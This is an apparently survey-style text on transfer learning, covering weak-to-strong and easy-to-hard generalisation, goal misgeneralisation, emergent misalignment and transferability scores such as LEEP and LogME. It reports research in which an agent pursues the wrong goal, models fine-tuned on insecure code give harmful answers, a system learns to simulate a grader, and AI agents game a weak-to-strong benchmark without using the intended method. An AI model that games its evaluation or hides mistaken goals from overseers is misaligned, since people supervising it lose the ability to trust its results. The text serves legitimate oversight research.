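A high transfer score is a good reason for the hospital to try a network, but the hospital should still test it on images from the new camera. It should also run that test on the fine-tuned network, because fine-tuning can make a network more or less robust, and the original network's scores wouldn't show the change.

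## Relying on transfer where correct behaviour cannot be checked

A hospital can test its network on images from a new camera because doctors can work out the right diagnoses. For some tasks, though, nobody can supply the right answers. For example, an AI system might write a million lines of code that no person could reliably judge. Its developers can still train it on programs short enough to check and hope that what it learns carries over to the long ones.

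Whether a system relies on transfer in this way depends on what people could check if they wanted to. Suppose a program predicts how a person would answer a question after thinking about it for a set amount of time.

- For five minutes of thinking, engineers can check any prediction by asking the person. They don't have to check them all. If they check 300 at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the program is wrong less than about 1% of the time.
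- If they can only afford to test predictions for up to two weeks of thinking, but use the program to predict the result of ten weeks, they are relying on transfer. The ten-week predictions are similar to ones they have checked, but they won't check any of them.
- If they want to know what the person values, rather than what the person would say, there may be nothing similar to check. A program could predict people's behaviour very well and still be wrong about their values.

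### The argument against trusting transfer

Some AI safety researchers doubt that a learning algorithm will reliably generalise to questions where nobody can tell whether it is generalising correctly. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can reliably grade a system's answers to some questions but not to others.
2. People will use the system for both.
3. A system can do well on all the questions people can grade and badly on the rest.
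4. If it does badly on the rest, nobody will be able to tell.

It follows that good grades don't justify trusting the system on the other questions. They don't show that it will fail there, either.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions fit any set of training data but differ on other inputs. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation establish a similar limit on learning without target labels. The practical question is how often a trained model learns a function that fits the training data but is wrong on other inputs.

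Other replies challenge different premises. Scalable oversight addresses premise 1 by helping people grade more, for example by having two AI systems debate an answer or by splitting a long task into parts that a person can check. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes that systems recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help, which would limit premise 2. Consistency training addresses premise 4, because contradictory answers reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. But a system can be consistently wrong. It might learn to predict what a human grader would say, and its answers would then be as consistent as the grader's beliefs. Paul Christiano and colleagues call this failure the human simulator.

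The most direct tests concern premise 3. Researchers take questions whose answers they know, withhold those answers during training, then use them to measure how well the model generalised.

### Strong models that learn from weak ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human grader and a large one in place of a system more capable than people. Their procedure at OpenAI had three steps:

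1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. This model is the supervisor, and it makes mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned the large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

Their main score is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (large model with correct answers − supervisor)

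If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that reproduced all of the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a large pre-trained model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted.

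| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | With the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% for the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
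| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | 30% to 40%, but partly by using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

The last task is the closest to how developers align chatbots today, and the results there were the worst.

The large gain on language tasks came from a change that lets the student disagree with its supervisor. Training aims at a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

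target = (1 − α) × (supervisor's probability of "yes") + α × (1 if the student leans towards "yes", otherwise 0)

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student leans towards "yes". With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so training favours the student's answer. This helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. Using the student's own answers in this way sometimes made the results worse when the models were close in size.

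A score can be positive even when the supervisor's labels made the student worse. A student that would have scored 68% with no fine-tuning and scores 66% after it still recovers 30% of the gap between 60% and 80%. This happened with some chess models, which did worse after learning from a much weaker supervisor than with no fine-tuning.

### What later studies confirmed and corrected

EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, replicated the basic effect consistently across 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most of the group's attempts to strengthen the effect failed, and only a version of the confidence method showed signs of helping consistently. The gains can also be modest, as when two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days refining four of the most promising methods on small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap.

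*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether a student model can outperform its supervisor because each has learned things the other hasn't. For example, a student that would score 60% alone might reach 75% with a supervisor that scores only 70%. If this explanation is right, a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the student should help less.

Training the student for too long can make it worse. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for students with good pre-training, which quickly overtook their supervisors and then slowly slipped back towards the supervisors' level. Students with poor pre-training never overtook their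 supervisors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions from theory, and adds that the supervisor must be fairly accurate and give reliable probabilities. More labels don't always help either. In a simplified mathematical setting, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds cases where the student beats its supervisor only if the number of labels lies between two limits, and others where more labels help as long as the student is large enough.

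The most important correction is that a student model can end up worse than its supervisor when the supervisor labels unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label corrupted ones for the student. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. A radiologist who labels scans from an unfamiliar machine could cause the same problem.

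Their remedy uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. Training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the most weight, although the student never saw a correct label. In image classification, text classification and tests of human preferences, the method beat the alternatives by over 30% under distribution shift. It seems less likely to help when all the supervisors share a mistake, because the student would learn that mistake at the start.

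### From easy questions to hard ones

In weak-to-strong experiments, the labels are partly wrong. Another way to imitate the problem is to train on correct answers to easy questions and test on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this with school and college science questions, trivia and maths problems. They sorted the questions by human measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, and by one measure based on models. Their score compares three results on the hard questions:

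gap recovered = (after easy examples − with no examples) ÷ (after hard examples − with no examples)

Llama-2-70b, which saw 8 to 10 solved examples in its prompt, usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, so easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones. The benefit shrank as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Easy examples could even be the better choice when experts make mistakes on hard ones. In one test, easy examples gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

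Ten examples can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge from pre-training, and don't claim that the model learned new skills.

Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well people do on them. Models fine-tuned on easy puzzles, with a rating cutoff between 800 and 1,300, improved on average and often kept their advantage on puzzles rated up to about 1,500. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

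Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that earlier studies overestimated this kind of transfer. They estimated difficulty from the past answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability is one point above the question's difficulty, and a 27% chance if it is one point below. The researchers divided each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Gains were mostly limited to nearby levels. On more distant levels, accuracy often fell below that of the model without fine-tuning, whether the training questions were easy or hard.

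This conflicts with Hase and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because Kordi and colleagues measure the gain over no training, while Hase and colleagues divide that gain by the gain from hard examples. If a model scores 60% with no examples, 60.9% with easy ones and 61% with hard ones, the easy examples provide 90% of the gain from hard ones but improve the score by less than a point. Kordi and colleagues also trained on small sets (about 117 questions per level on one benchmark) and used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not hold for larger sets or other training methods.

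The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy planning problems helped with harder ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this transfer. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones, although those trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones.

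Another option is to transfer the ability to grade answers instead of the ability to produce them. The 2024 paper *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trained a grading model on maths problems from the three easiest of five levels, then used it to score solutions to harder ones. A model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on a standard maths test when the grader picked the best of 1,024 attempts. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% after reinforcement learning with the grader's scores as rewards. A grader that makes many mistakes can still help if it ranks good solutions above bad ones more often than not.

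Difficulty for humans matters more for oversight than difficulty for models, because it determines what people can check. But Kordi and colleagues found that the two were only weakly related. The number of reasoning steps, for instance, had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one maths benchmark and −0.08 on another. Many of the "hard" questions in earlier studies may therefore have been fairly easy for the models, but an unsolved scientific problem probably won't be.

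### Why known answers can flatter a method

All these experiments need an answer key to score the results, and that makes them easier than the real problem in several ways.

Pre-training data may contain the answers to test questions, or something close to them, because people have written about almost any question with a known answer. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that their models had memorised some test questions. Burns and colleagues worry that it will be harder to bring out knowledge that people haven't written down. In one encouraging case, they used an older image classifier to supervise a network pre-trained without labels, and the network did much better than the classifier.

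Human mistakes may also be easier for a large model to copy than a small model's mistakes. A large model is trained on a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their errors. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, but that might not hold when the supervisors are people.

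Researchers can also use the answer key to improve a method, even unintentionally. On the language tasks, stopping training when performance against the correct answers peaked added 15 points to the gap recovered, but nobody could identify that moment without an answer key. The same problem arises in DomainBed when researchers choose settings using target data. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

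Finally, a method may score well without solving the problem it was meant to address. Anthropic had AI agents invent and test weak-to-strong methods, and took care to remove patterns that could reveal the answers. The agents still found ways to solve the maths and coding tasks without using the supervisor's labels or the student's hidden abilities. Such solutions could score very well, but their scores would not show whether people can supervise a stronger model.

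### When skill transfers and the goal does not

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong purpose. Plaut describes a 2022 demonstration by Langosco and colleagues using CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to jump over walls and gaps, avoid enemies and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent eventually collected it about 95% of the time.

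The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. Getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

This resembles a shortcut in an image classifier, but the consequences can be worse. A classifier that relies on ink markings makes more mistakes. The CoinRun agent remains competent, so a test of its ability to jump and dodge would show excellent transfer. If an agent's goal were harmful, better skills would let it do more damage.

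Moving the coin around during training should help, but engineers have to think of doing so first. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase is later in its way, the robot's training is equally consistent with breaking the vase and with leaving it alone.

Plaut and his collaborators tried letting the CoinRun agent hand over control to a mentor. Asking for help whenever the agent's most likely action had a low probability worked fairly well, as did asking at random moments. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for these methods to detect. Asking at random moments works because an agent that has played for a long time has probably missed the coin, and running to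 the wall does no harm before it asks. A robot about to break a vase would not have time to wait for a random moment to ask for help.

Plaut accepts that an agent with bad goals might avoid asking for help. He intends the method to be part of training, where an agent uncertain about its goal has a reason to ask.

### When narrow training spreads unwanted behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment. The transfer is strong but unwanted, and a developer who tested such a model only on code would miss it.

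In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied what determines how far the behaviour spreads. They first tried different learning schedules, hoping to find one that taught a model the narrow task equally well without the wider damage. They found no strong example, so changing the schedule doesn't look like an easy fix.

The damage was uneven across questions but not entirely random. The researchers could predict how well aligned a model's answer would be after the narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on the same question beforehand. Fine-tuning also changed this activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions. That is consistent with the model adjusting something general that affects its answers elsewhere, but doesn't prove it. Because the damage is uneven, a developer who tries only a few questions unrelated to the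 fine-tuning could easily miss it.

### When transfer helps and when it spreads an error

Training on easy science questions and training on insecure code may work in much the same way. In both cases, a small amount of training seems to make the model widely apply something it learned in pre-training. This is probably something like giving correct answers in the case of the science questions, and it is something harmful in the case of the insecure code.

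The accuracy of a supervisor's labels isn't enough to tell whether a student will learn the correct rule or the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose two supervisors each label 90% of examples correctly. One makes random mistakes, so the correct rule still predicts its labels best. The other always gets one kind of question wrong, which makes up 10% of the data, and gets everything else right. A student can fit the second supervisor's labels perfectly by learning the mistake. Burns and colleagues' early experiments are consistent with this, since students generalised better when their supervisors' errors were harder to imitate.

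Transfer is therefore most likely to support robust behaviour when the model has already learned the intended rule in pre-training and the training data include cases that distinguish that rule from the alternatives, such as levels with the coin on the left. It is most likely to spread an error when a wrong rule fits the data just as well, or when the people labelling the data all miss the same kind of mistake.

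Developers can partly test this transfer by training a model only on easier questions and holding back the hardest ones that people can still grade. If the model fails the held-back questions, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones. If it passes, that is some evidence that it will handle slightly harder questions, but Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that this evidence weakens quickly as the gap in difficulty grows. Developers can't run this test for behaviour that resembles nothing people can grade, such as acting on a person's values rather than predicting what they will say.

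## Whether transfer to a new task can be predicted before training on it

A hospital that wants to fine-tune a network on eye scans can choose from hundreds of pre-trained ones, which differ in architecture, size and pre-training data. Fine-tuning them all to find the best would take many training runs, because each network needs its own search for good settings. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) describes the usual test set-up, in which researchers try each of four learning rates with each of five levels of weight decay. That makes 20 training runs per network, or 220 for a choice among 11 networks.

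Calculating a transferability score for each network takes less computation than fine-tuning them all. Engineers run each network over the labelled target images without changing its weights, calculate the score from its outputs or features, and fine-tune only the networks that score highest. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports little consensus on which is the most reliable.

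### LEEP, step by step

*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score that uses the labels a network was originally trained on. Given an eye scan, a photograph classifier outputs a probability for each of its own labels, even though none of them is "diseased". If it tends to label diseased scans "jellyfish" and healthy ones "orange", these labels separate the two classes despite being wrong, so fine-tuning should be fairly easy.

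Suppose there are four target images, two from class 1 and two from class 2, and the source network has only two output labels, A and B. For both class 1 images, it gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. For both class 2 images, it gives A 0.2 and B 0.8.

The first step is to add up the probabilities for each combination of class and label and divide by the number of images. For class 1 and label A, this is (0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.45.

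| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Class 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The next step is to divide each entry by its column total, which gives the probability of each class given the label. The probability of class 1 given label A is 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.818, and the probability of class 2 given label B is 0.40 ÷ 0.45 = 0.889.

We then use these numbers to predict the class of each image. An image of class 1 gets the correct class with probability 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.111, or about 0.7475. For an image of class 2, the probability is 0.2 × 0.182 + 0.8 × 0.889, which happens to be the same.

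LEEP is the average natural logarithm of these probabilities, here ln 0.7475 = −0.291. The best possible score is 0. A network that gave all four images the same output would score ln 0.5 = −0.693, no better than a coin toss.

The score has two weaknesses. With ten equally common classes instead of two, an uninformative network scores ln 0.1 = −2.303, so LEEP falls as the number of classes rises, whatever the network has learned. And with very few images, a useless network can get a perfect score. If a network with four labels assigned a different one to each of four images with full confidence, every label would point to a single class, and LEEP would be 0. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable when there are too few examples per class.

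LEEP is provably never higher than the average log-probability that the best output layer could reach on the same images with frozen features, provided that the layers considered include LEEP's own simple predictor. This guarantee does not extend to fine-tuning the whole network, which changes the features.

### LogME, H-score and nearest neighbours

The other three scores use the features that feed a network's output layer.

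LogME, introduced in *LogME* (2021), measures how well a simple output layer on top of a network's features could explain the target labels, averaged over all the weights the layer might have. Suppose the layer has only four possible settings of its weights, all equally plausible in advance. The four settings give the correct labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 with one network's features, and 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 with another's. The second network has the best single setting, but the first gets the higher score because its average is 0.5 and the second's is 0.3. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Transferability* that averaging makes the score less prone to overfitting than using only the best weights.

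The H-score is high when the classes have very different average features and the features don't duplicate each other. With a single feature, the score is the share of the feature's variance that lies between the class averages. If the feature is 1 and 3 for two images of class 1, and 7 and 9 for two images of class 2, the total variance is 10 and the variance between the class averages (2 and 8) is 9, so the H-score is 0.9. If the values were 1 and 9 for class 1, and 3 and 7 for class 2, both averages would be 5 and the score would be 0. With many features, the calculation requires estimating how every feature varies with every other. A hospital with only 1,000 scans can't estimate this reliably for a ResNet-50's 2,048 features.

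k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) accuracy is the simplest of the four. Sorkhei and colleagues split the target training images into 80% and 20%. For each image in the smaller part, they find the 200 images in the larger part with the most similar features, and predict the class from those neighbours' labels. The score is the share of correct predictions. The number of neighbours made little difference in their tests, although a hospital with only 800 scans to search would probably want far fewer than 200.

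The forecast of relative transfer performance, the gain over training from scratch, also uses the score for a network with random weights. If k-NN accuracy is 60% with the pre-trained features and 20% with the random ones, the forecast is (60 − 20) ÷ 60, or about 67%. This ratio makes sense for an accuracy but is harder to interpret for a score like LEEP, which is never positive.

### Weighted Kendall's tau

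To test a score, researchers fine-tune all the networks anyway and check whether the score put them in the right order. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of networks:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, a fully reversed one has −1, and a random one has 0 on average. A tau of 0.6 means 80% of the pairs are in the right order.

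A hospital cares much more about finding the best network than about ranking the worst ones, so most studies give more weight to pairs that include a good network. A pair's weight is usually the sum of 1 ÷ true rank for its two networks. They then divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights. With three networks, the weights are 1.5 for the top two, 1.33 for the first and third, and 0.83 for the bottom two.

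| Mistake in the ranking | Kendall's tau | Weighted tau |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third place swapped | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| First and second place swapped | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Neither version accounts for how much the networks differ in accuracy. Swapping two networks carries the same penalty whether their accuracies are 90% and 89.9% or 90% and 60%.

### Ranking tasks is easier than ranking networks

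Nguyen and colleagues reported correlations above 0.94 between LEEP and accuracy after transfer, using linear correlation rather than tau. But they kept the network fixed and varied the target, building 200 tasks from CIFAR-100, each with 2 to 100 randomly chosen classes. Tasks with more classes are much harder, and LEEP automatically falls as classes are added, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

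Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) checked this in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* by adding a trivial score that just counts the target's classes. They also tried GBC, which measures how much the target classes overlap in the network's features. These are weighted taus, averaged over four large datasets from which they drew the tasks:

| Score | Number of classes varies | Always half of the classes |
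|---|---|---|
| GBC | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| LEEP | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| LogME | −0.78 | 0.46 |
| H-score | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Counting the classes | 0.87 | not usable |

Counting the classes in a task predicted transfer about as well as LEEP did. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's tau fell by half, and LogME went from worst to second best of these four.

The hospital's problem is different because it has one target and many networks. Nguyen and colleagues tested this case too, with all of CIFAR-100 as the target and nine networks pre-trained on ImageNet. LEEP predicted accuracy well when they retrained only the output layer. When they fine-tuned the whole network, neither LEEP nor the alternatives they tried, including ImageNet accuracy, predicted it well. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning depends on a network's architecture and size, which the scores don't measure.

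### A fixed ranking beats the scores

Later papers mostly test how well their scores work for choosing a network, and many use nearly the same benchmark of 11 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues noticed that seven of the 11 are different-sized versions of two designs, ResNet and DenseNet. The largest, ResNet-152, came first on eight of ten target datasets.

They therefore wrote down one fixed order, which starts with ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, alternates between the two designs from larger to smaller, and ends with two networks designed for phones and other small devices. It's the same for every target, so it uses no information about the target at all. These are the weighted taus:

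| Target | LogME | H-score | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Textures | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Food | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Pets | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

LogME had the best average of the six published scores they tested. Only the H-score on CIFAR-10 matched the fixed order.

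The 0.91 may be somewhat too high, because the order fits this benchmark's results so closely that hindsight could have influenced it. The order may well do worse on other targets.

 Even so, a benchmark that one fixed list can nearly solve doesn't test whether a score can match a network to a task.

Singh and colleagues then removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, which left seven networks, one from each family. On four of the six targets, every score's weighted tau fell below 0.6. Some of that drop could be noise, since with seven networks, swapping just the top two lowers a perfect weighted tau to 0.81. But the hospital usually has to choose between different designs of similar size, and none of the scores was reliable for that choice.

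The size of a score is also hard to interpret. On the pets dataset, a difference of 0.09 in LogME could correspond to a difference in accuracy of either 0.5 or 2.5 points. The score would therefore be little help to a hospital deciding whether to use a slower network because it scored better.

Tests on text have a similar flaw. In the language experiments in *LogME*, the weighted tau ranged from 0.53 to 1 across seven tasks. Singh and colleagues reprint the results for six of these tasks, and RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six. Always choosing RoBERTa would therefore have picked the best model each time.

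### 23 scores in four situations

Sorkhei and colleagues made a broader comparison of 23 existing scores, using four source datasets, 12 main target datasets and 11 architectures. Six of the scores measure only the distance between source and target images. The table gives the average weighted tau, first for absolute and then for relative transfer performance. The last row averages their results for individual targets.

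| What varies | k-NN | LEEP | LogME | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target images and task | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.55 | −0.47 / −0.13 | −0.43 / 0.34 |
| Target images only | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.31 |
| Number of target classes only | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.93 | −0.24 / −0.32 | −0.71 / −0.01 |
| Architecture only | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.26 / −0.26 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.45 |

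None of the 23 scores did well in every experiment. k-NN accuracy was the only one that stayed positive in all of them, and it was at or near the top in most. When both the images and the task varied, GBC (0.67) and LEEP (0.64) predicted absolute performance slightly better than k-NN accuracy.

The 0.90 in the first row is for ranking target tasks by how much they gain from a given source. That could help a company decide which of its projects would benefit most from a network it already has. Only the last row matches the hospital's problem. In that row, k-NN's taus are 0.60 and 0.49, so it orders roughly 75% to 80% of the weighted pairs correctly.

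When images and task both varied, the distance measures predicted relative performance well (their average had a tau of 0.70) but correlated negatively with absolute performance (−0.30). This makes sense because pre-training on photographs helps less when the target looks nothing like photographs, while final accuracy also depends on how hard the target is. A distance between two datasets can't help with choosing an architecture, since it's the same for every network trained on the same source.

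One of the 12 targets, a set of retina photographs graded for eye disease, is very close to the hospital's task. For choosing an architecture on this target, k-NN had a tau of 0.47, LogME 0.59 and LEEP 0.08. SFDA, a score based on combinations of features that separate the classes, had a tau of 0.80. But its tau was negative on four of the other targets, so the hospital would have had no good reason to pick it in advance.

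k-NN probably does well because it's close to a small version of the real task. If similar features already go with the same label, fine-tuning has less to do. It also makes fewer assumptions than its rivals. GBC, for instance, treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points.

### The best score depends on the test

Agostinelli and colleagues tested how much the set-up affects which method predicts transfer best. They ran 715,000 experiments, varying the collection of networks, the target dataset and the measure of success. These experiments are far from independent, because they reuse about 440 fine-tuned networks in different combinations, but they still show how easily a conclusion changes.

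In one scenario, the networks had the same architecture but were trained on different source datasets, and the task was to label every pixel of an image. LogME was the best of five scores in 56% of experiments. N-LEEP, a version of LEEP that uses clusters of similar features instead of the source labels, was best in 4%. In the other scenario, the networks had different architectures but were all trained on ImageNet, and the task was to classify images. N-LEEP was best in 73% of experiments and LogME in 17%.

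The choice of target dataset affected the ranking of the scores most. The researchers ranked the five scores in each experiment, changed only the target, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. The average tau was 0.23 in the first scenario and 0.62 in the second, so a paper that tests on two or three targets could easily pick the wrong score as the best. N-LEEP's success with architectures has some independent support, because it was also the best published score in Sorkhei and colleagues' test of architectures, with a tau of 0.61. But Agostinelli and colleagues' collection also contains several sizes of the same designs, so Singh and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

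The source dataset can matter just as much. ETran is a score that had done well on networks pre-trained on ImageNet, but Kazemi and colleagues found that its average correlation fell from 0.562 to 0.143 when the networks were pre-trained on CIFAR-100 instead.

### Medical images

Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven transferability scores on eight medical datasets. For each dataset, they compared 12 models with the same small architecture, ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet or on other medical images. They calculated the scores on all the training images and on random samples of them, then compared the resulting model rankings with the fine-tuning results.

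The scores agreed poorly with the fine-tuning results on every target, even when the researchers used all the training images. With small samples, the rankings also changed from one sample to another. For breast ultrasound, where a 5% sample contains about 27 images, LogME ranked the network pre-trained on blood cells first for some samples and last for others.

Transfer is hard to predict partly because the ranking of pre-trained networks may not be stable. The researchers measured success by accuracy and by AUROC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For breast ultrasound, a network pre-trained on colon tissue tied for second by accuracy but came eleventh by AUROC. The test set has only 156 images, so second place (85.9%) and sixth (83.3%) differ by four images, a gap too small for any score to predict reliably.

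Intuition isn't a reliable way to predict which pre-training data will transfer best. On a set of retinal scans, a network pre-trained on photographs of the retina reached 85.4%, one pre-trained on ImageNet reached 86.7%, and one pre-trained on images of colon tissue reached 90.5%. The amount of data may explain this better than the subject, since there were about 90,000 colon images and only 1,080 retina photographs.

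The scores also can't predict negative transfer, because they compare the sources with each other and not with training from scratch. On three sets of abdominal scans, networks that other researchers had trained only on the target did slightly better than all the fine-tuned ones. The training set-ups differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it's a good reason to include a run from scratch.

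### Measuring pre-training in units of target data

A different approach is to forecast how much a network will gain as it gets larger or receives more target data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, express the benefit of pre-training as an amount of target data. They fine-tune a pre-trained language model and record its loss, then work out how much target data a model of the same size would need to reach that loss from scratch. The extra data it would need is the effective data transferred, D_T. When target data are scarce, it follows a simple law:

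D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode the input tokens), and k, α and β are constants. Hernandez and colleagues believe that the exponents reflect how general the model is and how close the source is to the target. Closeness depends on which one is the source, so text may be closer to code than code is to text.

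Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, and that pre-training is worth D_T = 9 million tokens to a model fine-tuned on 1 million. The model then performs as if it had 10 million tokens, ten times the real amount. With 10 million tokens of real data, D_T grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, to 14.3 million. The total is then 24.3 million, only 2.4 times the real amount. Doubling the size of the model would raise D_T by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3.

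*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a formula that predicts the loss directly:

loss = (G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E

In this formula, p is the amount of pre-training data plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and the exponents differ from those in the first law. More pre-training shrinks the term with A but does not change G. If G = 1, A = 3 and β = 0.5, unlimited pre-training makes each target example as useful as ((3 + 1) ÷ 1)^(1 ÷ 0.5) = 16 would be without pre-training. This multiplier does not depend on the amount of target data, but under the first law it shrinks as target data grow, unless α is 1 or more. The two formulas can therefore give quite different forecasts for a large target dataset.

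Engineers have to estimate the constants in both formulas for each new task. To estimate α in the first law, they have to measure D_T for at least two amounts of target data, and to estimate β they need at least two sizes of model. Each measurement requires fine-tuning a pre-trained model and training others from scratch. They can do this with small models and small samples, then extrapolate to a large model, which could save a lot of money. But the forecast still depends on training runs on the target task, so it won't help a hospital that wants an answer before training anything.

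### What the scores are good for

A transferability score is best used to draw up a shortlist. If the hospital has 11 candidates and fine-tunes only the three with the highest k-NN accuracy, it needs 60 training runs instead of 220. With a tau of around 0.6, the shortlist could still miss the best network, but it will probably exclude the worst ones. The hospital should also add the largest network it can run, because size can be a strong guide, as Singh and colleagues' fixed order shows.

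Calculating the score on several random samples of the scans takes little compute and gives a rough idea of how far to trust the score. A network's rank means very little if it is first on one sample and last on the next.

Whether a score is worth using depends on the amount of target data. Claßen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the 546 breast scans, with up to 50 trials of settings for each source network, used only 0.42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with 66 kilowatt-hours for about 97,000 retinal scans. These networks are small, and large ones would use far more. Still, the scores are least reliable when target data are scarce, which is also when fine-tuning every candidate takes the least electricity.

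## Whether scores on known tasks predict performance on new ones

To calculate a transferability score, engineers need labelled examples of the target task and access to the network's outputs or features. Someone choosing between commercial language models often has neither, but does have many published scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and marking rules. A hospital might see that a model does well on medical exams and science questions, and hope that it will also summarise discharge letters well.

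Published scores could help with three different predictions:

- How a new model will do on an established benchmark. Other models have already taken the test, so their results show how it relates to other tests.
- How familiar models will do on a new benchmark. Their older scores may suggest which of them will come out ahead.
- How a new model will do on a task that nobody has scored. No model's results are available to show how hard the task is or what it has in common with existing tests.

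The discharge letters are an example of the last case. Most of the evidence comes from testing new models on established benchmarks, which is the easiest case, although some studies call these benchmarks "unseen" because the new model hasn't been tested on them.

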